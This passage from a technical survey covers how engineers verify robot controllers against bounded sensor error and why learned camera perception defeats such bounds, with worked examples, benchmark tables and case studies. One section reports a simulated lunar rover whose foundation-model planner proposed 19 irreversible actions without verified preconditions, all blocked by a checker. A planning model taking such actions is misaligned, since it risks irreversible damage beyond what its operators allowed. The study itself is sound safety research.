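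Hagemeier and colleagues proved that finding such strategies is 2-EXP-complete. The backup goal doesn't raise the complexity class, because their task language is so compact that the problem is equally hard with only one goal and reliable inputs. They compared three algorithms on puzzles about hikers, sheep and traps, with a limit of 30 minutes. The algorithm that works directly on automata has the best possible worst-case bound but solved the fewest puzzles. A method based on a more expressive logic has a far worse bound, but it solved the most puzzles and took at most 2.5 times as long as solving for the two goals separately. Worst-case complexity can therefore be a poor guide to running time, although the puzzles were much simpler than a robot's physical surroundings.

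### Expected performance over a set of models

An engineer may know the probabilities of sensor errors only roughly. *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025), a Robohub article by Maris Galesloot, describes a method for a set of POMDPs that can differ in where an obstacle is or how accurate a sensor is. The correct model is unknown, so the method looks for a controller whose expected performance in the worst model is as good as possible.

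The algorithm alternates between finding the model in which the current controller performs worst and adjusting the controller to do better in that model. Take, for example, the five-reading plan for the circular track. Suppose the readings are independent and each is a 2 with probability 1/3 in one model and 1/2 in another. The second model is worse, and the plan succeeds there with probability 1 − (1/2)^5 = 31/32. Now add a model in which the robot starts at station 0 and the sensor always adds 2. The robot sees only 2s, so the plan never succeeds. If the robot commands +1 after the fifth 2 instead of reporting failure, it always succeeds in the new model and does at least as well as before in the other two, but it can no longer be sure of recognising a failure.

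Galesloot reports that the method can handle more than 100,000 models. In tests, all in discrete simulated environments, its controllers coped better with differences between models than several standard controllers did, including in environments outside the original set. For a robot avoiding a rock in an unknown position, a controller with only two memory states came close to the best possible performance. The guaranteed figure applies only if the true model belongs to the set, so the good results in other environments are encouraging but come with no guarantee.

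## Checking a learned controller against every bounded sensor error

Galesloot's method trains a controller to do well on average in the worst of many models. A learned controller, usually a neural network, needs a separate proof to have a worst-case guarantee. Because the controller fixes the robot's choices, each robot node in the search tree keeps only the branch for the action the controller would take there, while the nature nodes keep all their branches.

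Checking a controller is easier than finding a plan. If the controller π uses only the latest reading, the next state is

x' = f(x, π(h(x, v)), w),

which depends only on the present state and on nature's choices of v and w. The engineer can therefore follow a single set of possible states forward in time, without a separate belief set for every series of readings. If the controller has a memory, its contents become extra state variables. In a finite model, the controller succeeds exactly when no path from a starting state stops or circles outside the goal.

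A single failing path shows that a controller does not guarantee success. Suppose the robot in the eight-cell corridor always moves towards cell 5 according to its latest reading, and stops when it reads 5. In cell 4, it can read 5 and stop in the wrong cell. This failure rules out only that controller, since the ten-move plan that ignores the sensor still works.

The methods below assume that the controller receives a few numbers, such as a position and a speed, each with a known error bound, which camera images rarely have. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2026), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, apply the value function from the known-state game to controllers that may be learned or may be black boxes. When the controller is fixed, the minimum over commands drops out of the Hamiltonian, which leaves

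H(x, p) = max over v and w of p · f(x, π(h(x, v)), w).

If the engineer can only query the controller, sampled errors v may miss the worst one, so a proof also needs a limit on how much the command can change between samples. Lin and colleagues argue that earlier methods, which approximate the reachable sets, often work only for certain controllers and systems or give overly cautious results. A value function on a grid avoids much of that approximation, but it is practical only up to about six state variables. For larger systems, most tools propagate sets forward.

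### From one box of states to the next

A reachability tool repeats four steps in every control period:

1. Take a box that contains every state the robot could be in.
2. Widen it by the sensor error to get a box of possible readings.
3. Calculate bounds on the network's output over all those readings.
4. Apply every command within those bounds, and every disturbance, to every state in the first box, and enclose the results in a new box.

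As with belief sets, success requires the last box to lie inside the goal, and safety requires that no box, including those for the time between control steps, touches a forbidden state.

Step 4 can make the boxes far too large. Take the positioning robot with x' = x + u and no disturbance, starting between 0.2 and 0.3 m, with a sensor error of at most 0.05 m and the rule u = −y. The readings lie in [0.15, 0.35], so the commands lie in [−0.35, −0.15]. Adding the two intervals gives

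x' in [0.2 − 0.35, 0.3 − 0.15] = [−0.15, 0.15].

The true range is [−0.05, 0.05], because x' = x − (x + v) = −v. To end at −0.15 m, the robot would have to start at 0.2 m and get a reading of 0.35 m, an error of 0.15 m. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible case because it treats u as independent of x. The excess grows with each move, because a box of half-width r becomes one of half-width 2r + 0.05. After ten moves, the calculated box extends about 102 m to either side of zero, while the real robot stays within 0.05 m of zero after its first move.

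We can fix this by recording where each uncertainty comes from. We write x = 0.25 + 0.05a and v = 0.05b, where a and b can each be anything from −1 to 1. Then u = −0.25 − 0.05a − 0.05b, and x' = x + u = −0.05b because the a terms cancel. A set written with shared symbols like these is called a zonotope.

A neural network is nonlinear, so a tool encloses its output between two linear functions of the reading. A common type of neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). If z lies between −0.1 and 0.3, the output never rises above the line 0.75z + 0.075 and never falls below zero. The upper line is loosest at z = 0, where it is 0.075 too high, and halving the range of z halves that gap. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) describes CROWN and related methods, which propagate such bounds through the known weights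 of a trained network. If one of these methods proves that a network's output is always within 0.01 m of −y, the cancellation still works and the robot is certain to finish its move within 0.06 m of zero. These methods bound the network's output but not its distance from an unknown true function. If a second network predicts the robot's motion, a proof also needs a bound on its prediction error.

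Splitting the starting interval also helps. If a tool cuts it into ten pieces and applies plain interval arithmetic to each, every piece ends within 0.06 m of zero. But the new sensor error has spread each piece over nearly the whole range, so the bound grows to 0.17 m on the next move unless the tool splits again. With several state variables, every split multiplies the number of pieces.

If the last box extends outside the goal, the controller may be faulty or the bounds may be too loose. Tools therefore also simulate individual runs to look for a real failure. If they find neither a proof nor a failure, they return "unknown".

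### What the tools could prove in 2026

The ARCH workshop runs a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify neural controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the results of four tools on twelve benchmarks. Some of them are:

| Task | State variables | Network's hidden layers | Requirement | Time needed for a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car that suddenly slows down | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | Safety | 0.1 to 3.2 s |
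| Steadying a cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 3 of 20 | Success | 0.04 to 7.1 s |
| Driving a wheeled vehicle to a target | 4 | 1 of 500 | Success | 7 to 11 s |
| Driving round an obstacle to a goal, ordinary training | 4 | 2 of 64 | Both | 135 s and 412 s; a third tool failed |
| The same task, training on sets of states | 4 | 2 of 64 | Both | 2.3 to 33 s |
| Bringing a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 3 of 64 | Success | 33 s and 58 min; a third tool failed |
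| Keeping to a speed limit while docking a spacecraft | 4 | 2 of 256 | Safety | No proof |

Success can therefore be proved for small networks, even with twelve state variables. How a network was trained can matter more than its size. The two obstacle controllers have the same architecture, but the tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one with ordinary training and 2.3 seconds to verify the one whose training updated the weights on whole sets of possible states. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 640 pieces for the first controller and 25 for the second.

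Each proof covers only a small set of starting states. For the wheeled vehicle, the set is a square of positions with sides of 0.05, a range of headings of 0.01 radians and a similarly narrow range of speeds. If the unit of length is a metre, covering one square metre and every heading at those speeds would require about 250,000 such sets. At seven seconds each, the proofs would take three weeks on one machine. For the quadrotor, the tool JuliaReach could prove success only from a starting set with a hundredth of the required width in each dimension.

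Whether a controller meets its requirement also depends on how its timing is modeled. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its requirement when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, models the updates as continuous, and the same controller fails the requirement under that model.

In every benchmark, the network receives the exact state, with no sensor error. Step 2 of the calculation can easily include sensor error, but a new error then enters at every control step, so the boxes grow faster. Sasaki and colleagues already suspect that frequent control steps are why most tools fail on one benchmark, balancing a pole on a cart. CORA solved it only with the starting set shrunk to 40% of its original width in each direction.

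Progress from 2025 to 2026 was mostly in speed. The benchmarks were the same, and the returning tools proved and refuted essentially the same cases. JuliaReach's running time fell from 40 minutes to 14 on a double pendulum, and from 232 seconds to 66 on one of the rotating-weight tasks.

Current robot policies are far larger than these networks, which have at most a thousand neurons and twelve inputs. The spacecraft controller has about 68,000 weights, while OpenVLA, a 2024 policy that takes camera images and written instructions, has about seven billion. Faster computers alone won't be enough to verify policies that large, because the bounds also tend to get looser with each layer.

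### A certificate that falls until the robot arrives

A certificate function avoids following the robot step by step. It assigns each state a number V(x), and the proof consists of showing, for some fixed amount c above zero, that:

- V is never negative.
- From every state in a chosen region outside the goal, every allowed error and disturbance leads to a state in that region where V is lower by at least c.
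- From inside the goal, no allowed error or disturbance takes the robot out again.

The robot must then arrive within V(x)/c steps, because otherwise V would become negative. Control engineers call such a function a Lyapunov function.

Suppose the positioning robot uses a more cautious rule, u = −y/2, with the same sensor error of up to 0.05 m. Its next position is x/2 − v/2, which is at most |x|/2 + 0.025 m from zero. Let V(x) = |x|, and define the goal as all positions within 0.06 m of zero. Outside the goal, V falls by more than 0.03 − 0.025 = 0.005 m per move. A move that starts inside the goal ends at most 0.055 m from zero, and so stays inside. This proves that a robot starting 1 m from zero reaches the goal within 188 moves. It actually takes at most seven, because V falls much faster far from the goal. With a goal radius of 0.05 m, the proof fails because a robot just outside the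 goal might make almost no progress.

For more complicated systems, a second neural network can represent V. Training makes V decrease only along sampled motions, so a solver divides the region into boxes and bounds the change in V over each box and every allowed error. If it finds a state where V doesn't fall enough, the engineer adds that state to the training data and trains again. Ataei and colleagues note that others have used CROWN-type methods to certify the Lyapunov stability of neural controllers in this way.

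The solver checks only one control step, so looseness in the bounds doesn't build up over hundreds of steps as it does in reachability analysis. But it has to check the whole region. Cutting each of four variables into 100 intervals would produce 10^8 boxes, though practical solvers split only where the bounds are too loose.

When the sensor doesn't measure the whole state, the controller needs an observer, which may be a neural network, to turn past readings into an estimate z. The distance to the goal alone then no longer works as a certificate, because a wrong estimate can make the robot move away from the goal. For example, if the positioning robot uses u = −z/2 and is at 0.1 m when its estimate is −1 m, it moves to 0.6 m.

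The certificate therefore has to include the error in the estimate, e = x − z. Let the observer update z by adding the command and half the difference between the reading and the old estimate. The two errors then satisfy

|x'| ≤ |x|/2 + |e|/2 and |e'| ≤ |e|/2 + 0.025.

A suitable certificate is V = max(|x|, 1.2|e|). Whenever V is above 0.07 m, it falls by at least 0.005 m per move, so the robot is guaranteed to come within 0.07 m of zero and stay there. The robot can't calculate V because it doesn't have the true value of x, but it can count its moves and stop after the number the proof gives.

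In a fully learned version, the engineer trains the controller, the observer and V together as three networks. The solver must check every combination of true state, estimate and sensor error. If the observer estimates four state variables, the total number of variables rises to eight and the number of boxes rises from 10^8 to 10^16, before the solver divides the range of sensor errors.

### A verified filter around an unverified policy

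An engineer can guarantee a robot's safety without verifying its policy by placing a small, verified filter between the policy and the motors. The filter passes a command only if the command is safe in every state consistent with the sensor readings, and otherwise substitutes a safe one. The proof then needs to cover only the filter, the robot's dynamics and the sensor.

A filter that is safe with exact readings may leave no margin for error. For example, if it lets a vehicle drive on as long as the vehicle can still stop before a wall, a sensor that overstates the distance by a millimetre can cause the vehicle to touch the wall. Teuber (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, observes that some control strategies with a formal safety proof become unsafe under tiny input or output errors, and proposes a robustness condition that excludes them. With this condition, the proofs can hold for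 unlimited running time despite small errors in sensing, computation and actuation.

Many filters use a control barrier function, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. These filters keep the function from falling too quickly as it nears zero. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) adds a margin to this condition and proves that a continuous controller that meets it keeps the robot in the safe set when the error in the estimated state is small enough. The proof converts the sensor error into an error in the command. A larger margin generally gives a stronger guarantee but makes the controller more sensitive, so the paper recommends starting with a small margin and gradually increasing it. The guarantee does not cover progress toward the goal, since a filter can reject every command that would bring the robot closer.

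*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between safety and success with a simulated rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at an uncrewed lunar base. A foundation model, a large general-purpose neural network, proposes the rover's steps. In one mission a power unit has failed, and the only working replacement modules are in units that are switched on. Removing one permanently damages its connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth, which takes about five minutes to arrive.

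The checker treats reversible and irreversible actions differently. The rover may try a reversible action, such as picking up a part from its recorded place, unless it knows that a precondition is false. Before an irreversible action, it must verify every precondition by measurement. The planner's statements and the inventory record do not count as evidence. The checker finds the set of measurements that uses the fewest resources to verify the preconditions before any deadlines pass.

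Huang and colleagues prove that no irreversible action starts when its precondition is false, whatever the planner proposes and even if every entry in the inventory is wrong. The proof assumes that conclusive measurements are correct and that each action changes only what its description lists. The first assumption is the counterpart of assuming that a position sensor's error is bounded.

Their result about completion needs much more:

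- The planner returns a valid plan of limited length whenever one exists.
- Such a plan exists in every situation the rover can get into.
- Each action has a positive chance of working when its preconditions are true, and a positive chance of giving conclusive evidence that it worked.

Under these conditions, the rover finishes with probability one, either at a verified goal or in a "certified hold". A hold comes with a proof that some irreversible action the planner needed can't be carried out safely for the rest of the mission. Because a hold resembles Donald's recognised failure, the result isn't a worst-case guarantee of success. If no action fails, the number of planning rounds is also limited, but the limit for the repair missions is more than 1,400, and the rover stops after 200 calls to the planner. With this cut-off, only the safety proof still applies, not the completion proof.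 Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no one can assume a foundation model always finds a plan.

In 58 simulated runs with the foundation model, the checker blocked all 23 irreversible actions whose preconditions had not been verified. The experimenters had inserted four of these, and the model had proposed the other 19 in normal operation. In 36 runs under a rule that allowed any action not known to be wrong, the rover carried out 21 such actions, and eight did harm. The checker also helped the rover finish runs in which cargo had to go to an occupied place. The rover finished five of seven such runs with the checker and two of nine under the permissive rule.

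Requiring verification before every action, including reversible ones, can prevent a robot from completing its task. In separate trials with a simpler planner, this rule left the rover stuck 328 times. In nearly all of these cases, the rover could not determine what its gripper was holding. It needed an empty gripper to read a label, but it could not put the item down without first confirming that a shelf was free.

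The trials also show what happens when the measurement assumption fails. With up to 2% of observations wrong, there were no harmful actions in 5,000 trials. With 5% wrong, there were harmful actions in 2 of 1,000 trials, and with 10% wrong, in 4 of 1,000. The simulated rover's own observations were wrong 0.7% of the time. These figures are encouraging, but the errors were random, and a worst-case error could falsify exactly the measurement that matters.

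### How much sensor error a controller tolerates

A controller's tolerated error is the largest sensor error bound for which its guarantee still holds. An engineer can search for this value instead of checking only one bound. A larger bound allows every error that a smaller one does, so a guarantee that fails at one bound also fails at every larger bound. The engineer can therefore repeatedly test the midpoint of the remaining range and discard the half that cannot contain the tolerated error.

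The positioning robot with u = −y starts between 0.2 and 0.3 m and must end within 0.06 m of zero. It tolerates a sensor error of up to 0.06 m, because its final distance from zero equals the sensor error. Plain interval arithmetic can't prove success even with a perfect sensor. Splitting the starting range into ten pieces proves a tolerated error of 0.05 m, splitting it into a hundred proves 0.059 m, and using shared symbols proves the full 0.06 m. A proof gives a lower limit on the tolerated error that may be well below the true value.

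Searching for failures can give an upper limit on the sensor error a controller tolerates. *RL Robustness Analysis* (2024) uses stochastic optimization to look for changes in steering, friction and sensor noise that make trained driving policies fail. Any failure within a given error bound shows that the controller doesn't tolerate that bound, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that it does.

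Success and safety have separate limits on sensor error. If the positioning robot has walls one metre either side of zero, a sensor error of 0.5 m never makes it touch a wall, but it may finish half a metre from its goal. The robot tolerates errors of almost a metre for safety and only 0.06 m for success, so a figure for tolerated error means little without the guarantee it applies to.

When there are several kinds of error, a single number can't describe how much a controller tolerates, because it may tolerate a large error in position or in speed but not both at once. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) describes tolerance as the set of changes to a finite model under which a fixed controller remains safe. Each change adds transitions that the designer hadn't expected, such as a commanded move that leaves the robot where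 it was. The analysis leaves out physically impossible changes. It covers only safety, and it concerns errors in the model of the surroundings rather than in the sensor.

If a controller tolerates too little error, the designer may be able to repair it. *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that automates this repair for controllers written as explicit rules. Like the finite-model analysis, the method proves only safety. In the paper's example, a heater and cooler must bring a pool to between 30 and 40°C each time they act. The original rules allow any change that would bring the measured temperature into that range. If the sensor reads 29°C when the water is at 32°C, they allow a rise of 11 degrees, which would heat the water to 43°C.

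The repaired controller chooses only changes that work for every temperature the reading allows. With an error of up to 3 degrees, a reading of 29°C means that the water is between 26 and 32°C, and any rise from 4 to 8 degrees is safe. For a reading T and an error of at most e, the change d has to satisfy

30 ≤ T − e + d and T + e + d ≤ 40.

Such a d exists only if 2e is at most 10, so the repaired controller tolerates errors of up to 5 degrees. The original rules can fail with an error of one degree, because a reading of 29°C at a true 30°C allows a rise to 41°C.

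Kobayashi and colleagues repair a controller in two ways. The first repair allows an action only if every original rule that might apply would allow it. The second may use one rule's action in a situation that another rule originally covered. In an energy-saving version of the pool, the controller may change the temperature by at most 4 degrees when the water is already in range. Suppose the reading means the water could be anywhere from 30 − 2e to 30°C. The coldest possible water needs a rise of at least 2e, but the rule for water in range allows at most 4 degrees, so the first repair works only up to an error of 2 degrees. With the second repair, if the controller may treat all doubtful cases as cold water, the limit is again 5 degrees.

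eeNews Europe's *Transforming uncertain control systems* describes a method of this kind that produces the limit as a formula, which developers can use to pick a suitable sensor from a catalogue.

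## Why learned perception has no reliable error bound

Manufacturers can state a firm error limit for some sensors. A rotary encoder measures the angle of a joint by counting marks on a disc. With 4,096 marks per turn, neighbouring marks are about 0.088° apart, so rounding to the nearest mark causes an error of at most 0.044°. The engineer adds whatever error remains after calibration. A laser range finder times a pulse of light to a surface and back, and a timing error of 0.1 nanoseconds changes the measured distance by 1.5 cm. Both devices can fail outright, for instance when a coupling slips or the beam passes through glass, but an engineer can list such conditions and exclude them.

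Learned perception, a trained model that turns images or other raw signals into an estimate of the state, has no comparable limit. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, contrast it with traditional sensors: these models come without an error specification, and engineers know little about where they stop working. A position estimate from a camera has the form

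y = n(c(x, e)),

where c(x, e) is the image that the camera takes in state x under conditions e, and n is the network. The conditions include shadows, rain, dirt on the lens and paint on the ground. To bound the error, an engineer would need to know every image that could arise in each state.

The network's weights are known, and tools such as CROWN can bound its output over any specified set of images. But the relevant set is hard to specify because, as Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) point out in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, many arrays of pixel values aren't possible photographs, and no formula describes those that are.

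Test data can't establish a reliable error bound for learned perception. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that a network learns from a finite set of images, while light, weather and camera faults vary widely in operation. Six conditions with ten settings each give a million combinations, and 4,000 tests cover at most 0.4% of them.

Similar images can give very different estimates, which limits what we can learn from tests. An image of 360 by 200 pixels in three colours contains 216,000 numbers, and tiny changes to many of them can add up. Suppose an estimate in metres is a weighted sum of these numbers, each between 0 and 1, with weights of 0.001 or −0.001. Changing every number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, shifts the estimate by 0.85 m if every change has the same sign as its weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel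 out and typically shift it by about 2 mm. Tests with random noise can therefore miss the changes that cause the largest errors.

### One wrong reading in the corridor

In the eight-cell corridor, the robot has to stop in cell 5, and the claimed sensor error is at most one cell. Suppose the sensor is a camera with a network that estimates the cell number. The robot is in cell 8, but glare on the wall makes the network return 2.

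Under the claimed bound, the robot must be in cell 1, 2 or 3. The plan for this reading is two moves left and four moves right. The robot actually starts in cell 8, moves to cell 6, then returns to cell 8, where the wall blocks its last two moves. It stops there with the belief set {5}. As on the circular track, the update removed the true state. The proof does not reveal this error because the bound is one of its assumptions.

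The ten-move plan that ignores the sensor still works. It takes four more moves than the plan for a reading of 2, but no misreading can affect it.

A robot that keeps checking its readings might detect the problem. After the first move left, it is in cell 7, while its belief set is {1, 2}. A correct reading of 7 would contradict the belief set, leaving no possible state. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it can't happen under the assumed bound. If the network's readings stay six cells too low, the contradiction appears only after the fifth of the six moves.

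### Finding failures in a taxiing aircraft

TaxiNet is an experimental network from Boeing for keeping an aircraft on the centreline of a runway. A camera on the right wing takes an image, the network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple controller sets the steering.

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) ran more than 4,000 simulated tests of 30 seconds each, varying the time of day, clouds, rain, starting position and heading. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in the first ten seconds and stay there. It met this requirement in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. In the remaining runs, more than a third of the total, it stayed on the runway but did not meet the requirement.

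To find out which part of the system was responsible, Fremont and colleagues repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network's errors had caused all the failures. Some of the causes were ordinary:

- The light was dim in the early morning.
- Another runway crossed the test runway about 1,450 m along it and interrupted the markings.
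- On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image. When the testers turned off shadows in the simulator, the irregular afternoon results disappeared.

After retraining on more varied images, the best new network met the requirement in 86% of runs and left the runway in 0.5%. Runway departures fell by a factor of 18, but task failures fell only by a factor of about three. Improving the network in one place could also make it worse elsewhere. When Fremont and colleagues added images of the runway crossing to one training set, overall success fell from 82% to 73%. Test results for an old network therefore may not hold for its replacement.

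These percentages depend on the mix of test conditions, and TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy. But the experiment is strong evidence that a controller that works with correct estimates can fail often when its estimates come from a neural network.

Chakraborty and Bansal used backward reachability instead of random runs to look for failures. They had a flight simulator produce the camera image at each of about a million combinations of position and heading, recorded the controller's command for each image, and calculated which states led off the runway. This took about 6.5 hours. They estimated that simulating runs from about 100,000 starting states would take 67.5 days.

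The calculation showed that from some starting states, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, and the controller followed it off the runway. A random search needed an average of 145 runs to find one such failure. When the researchers covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft completed its task.

The aircraft also succeeded from the same place at night, because the marking was too dark to see. From some starting states near the left edge of the runway, however, it succeeded in the morning and failed at night, because the centreline was too dark. An engineer therefore can't test only in the worst light and assume that other conditions are easier. The calculation also doesn't prove that the remaining states are safe, since it used one runway, two times of day and only the states on a grid.

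### Errors that a single number can't describe

The size of a perception error often depends on the system's state. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of camera images that blur at high speed and laser beams that reflect when the sensor faces certain surfaces. TaxiNet makes unusually large errors when the aircraft is near the edge of the runway and pointing away from the centre, because the camera then sees less of the runway. A bound based on typical positions would be too small near the edge, where a steering mistake is most dangerous.

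A single error bound for all states can also be needlessly large. Suppose the positioning robot with u = −y starts up to 1 m from zero, its sensor error is at most half its distance from zero, and the disturbance is at most 0.02 m. Its next distance is then at most half the old one plus 0.02 m, so over many moves this limit falls towards 0.04 m. A single bound would have to be 0.5 m to cover the starting positions, and would guarantee only that the robot ends each move within 0.52 m of zero. The better result requires an error bound for each state, which is even harder to establish for a camera.

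The largest errors aren't always the ones that cause failure. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) found that the states where TaxiNet's estimates were poor could differ considerably from the states from which the aircraft failed. An error that is harmless in the middle of the runway may be serious near its edge.

Errors can also persist from one image to the next. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* that a dangerous area that is hard to detect at one moment will probably be hard to detect at the next. Once such errors exceed the bound, their persistence can hide the contradiction that would have exposed them, as it does for most of the corridor run.

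Missed and invented objects don't fit the model of bounded sensor error. In one of Miao and colleagues' simulated driving scenes, rain and fog kept the network from detecting a vehicle. A network that detects no vehicle outputs no distance for it, so widening the bound on reported distances doesn't put the vehicle back into the belief set. Ravichandran and colleagues likewise distinguish failed detections from errors in the estimated state.

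In a second experiment, Chakraborty and Bansal studied a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal in an office building. The robot received its exact position and speed, but a network chose its route from camera images. They calculated the states from which the robot would reach the goal without a collision. In some of the other states, the network directed the robot into a glass door with the floor visible through it, or through a gap too narrow for it. In another, the network chose a point inside a wall, but it chose a more suitable point when the researchers changed the wall's colour. No bound on the position error would have excluded these failures, because the position was exact.

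The main risk of missing an object is to safety. False detections mainly threaten task success, because a robot that stops for an obstacle that isn't there may remain safe but will never reach its goal if the false detection persists.

People can also cause errors deliberately by changing what the camera sees. A worst-case proof covers such attacks only while the errors stay within the bound, and an attacker can look for changes that push them past it. In the weighted-sum example, chosen changes had more than 400 times the effect of random ones. The runway patch also shows that altering one small part of a scene can determine whether an aircraft completes its task. A misleading marking had caused the aircraft to fail, and the researchers used the patch to correct the failure.

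Finally, conditions can change after the tests. If someone bumps the camera, replaces a lamp or repaints the floor, the old measurements no longer support the bound.

### Robot policies after a change of camera, light or layout

Vision-language-action policies are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Many do not produce a separate position estimate, so there may be no estimate whose error an engineer could bound. Tests can still measure how often the arm completes its task when conditions change.

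Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten such policies in simulation, changing one kind of condition at a time. Some of the success rates, in percent, were:

| Policy | Original conditions | Changed camera | Changed lighting | Changed layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 72.3 |
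| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 34.3 |

Fei and colleagues turned the camera by 2° to 10°, moved it up to twice as far away, or shifted it around the scene within cones of 15° to 75°. They describe these changes as modest, but not all of them were. A success rate averaged over such different changes doesn't show how small a change can cause failure.

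Even a small camera turn can matter, though. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) attributes this sensitivity to training on 2D images without information about the camera's position, which leads policies to overfit to their training viewpoints. For a policy that has learned to reach for objects using one fixed camera, turning that camera by 5° shifts the apparent position of an object 1 m away by about 9 cm.

*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same weakness in a newer policy, whose success rate fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera changed and to 67.3% when the layout changed. Different lighting lowered it by only 1.6 percentage points. Good results under one kind of change therefore don't predict good results under another.

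Changes can also interact. Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials of OpenVLA-OFT for each of several single changes and for each pair of them. Pairs consistently lowered performance more than the separate effects would predict, so testing conditions one at a time can overstate robustness.

Tests can miss a policy's sensitivity to one camera when the policy can also use a second. Many robot arms have a wrist camera, which stays in its usual place when testers move the camera that views the whole scene. Three of the policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials using the wrist camera when the scene camera's images were blacked out. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore blocks the wrist view in both training and testing, so its absolute success rates are not comparable with those from tests that keep the wrist camera.

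Training on more varied conditions can reduce the problem considerably. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a changed camera, and from 67.9% to 79.5% overall. With a changed starting pose of the arm, its success rate was only 30.3%.

*From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) presents a policy designed to cope with different viewpoints and shows it running on a real robot while a person moves a hand-held camera. Sensitivity to the camera is thus a weakness of particular policies, and designers can reduce it. But many successful runs from new viewpoints don't establish a limit on what the policy might do from an untested one.

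### What proofs assume about perception

*SCOPE* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone planner that shows where the sensing assumption enters a success guarantee. The planner divides the surroundings into small cubes, each marked free, occupied or unknown, and lets the drone enter a position only if all the space it needs there is marked free. It draws a route to the goal that may pass through unknown space, finds the first place where the drone would need unknown cubes, and looks for a viewpoint from which to observe them. If the drone can't reach that viewpoint, the planner first clears a way to it.

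Yuan and colleagues prove that the drone reaches its goal whenever the planner's set of moves contains a finite sequence of safe observations that leads there. They assume an exhaustive search and "ideal monotone sensing", in which each observation marks unknown cubes as free or occupied and recorded labels never need correcting.

If the sensor misses a glass door and the map marks the cubes there as free, the planner will certify a route through the glass. If the map wrongly marks the only doorway as occupied, the drone stays safe but can't reach its goal. In both cases the search works correctly, but the map is wrong. The drone reached its goal in all 100 randomised tasks in simulation, and Yuan and colleagues also demonstrated the planner on a real drone in four settings. These results are good evidence that the search works, but they don't prove that the map is always right.

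Another approach replaces the camera with a learned model that generates images for each state, so that a tool can check the controller against all of them. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) evaluates such a model on aircraft taxiing and emergency braking in a car. It describes the braking task as still open. An earlier method for the same task divided the starting states into a grid of 100 by 100 cells and checked every image that its model could generate for each cell.

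Such a check doesn't require an error bound, but the proof covers only the images the model can generate. If no generated image contains the aircraft's shadow, the proof doesn't cover clear afternoons when the shadow is visible. The 2026 paper compares its model's output with real examples kept out of training. This measures how closely the two agree on those examples, but it can't show that the model generates every image the camera might capture.

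### Choosing a larger bound

Lin and colleagues point out that an engineer can always choose a bound large enough to contain every error in use, though a larger bound makes the results more cautious. This is true of numerical errors, but the engineer still has to determine how large the bound must be, and the largest error in a test may be smaller than the largest in operation. Geng and colleagues note that worst-case bounds on perception may require strong assumptions, and that a bound chosen by hand doesn't provide a formal guarantee.

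In their own taxiing experiment, Lin and colleagues chose error bounds that contained a given share of TaxiNet's errors on simulated test images, then calculated whether errors within those bounds could push the aircraft off the runway within 20 seconds. For an aircraft starting on the centreline, they proved safety for bounds that contained up to 99.68% of the test errors. With a larger bound that contained 99.7%, the original controller was no longer safe, although a retuned one was.

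Errors outside the bound matter even though they are rare. If the camera takes 20 images a second and errors are independent, about 72% of 20-second runs include at least one error outside the 99.68% bound. Such an error doesn't necessarily cause an accident, but the proof doesn't cover any run in which one occurs.

A larger error bound makes success harder to guarantee, because the robot must confirm that it has reached its goal. Over a long task, the positioning robot can guarantee a final distance of 0.02 m plus the sensor bound, so a goal of radius 0.06 m allows a bound of at most 0.04 m. If a network is usually accurate to 0.03 m but can be wrong by 0.5 m, the bound must be 0.5 m, and no winning strategy exists.

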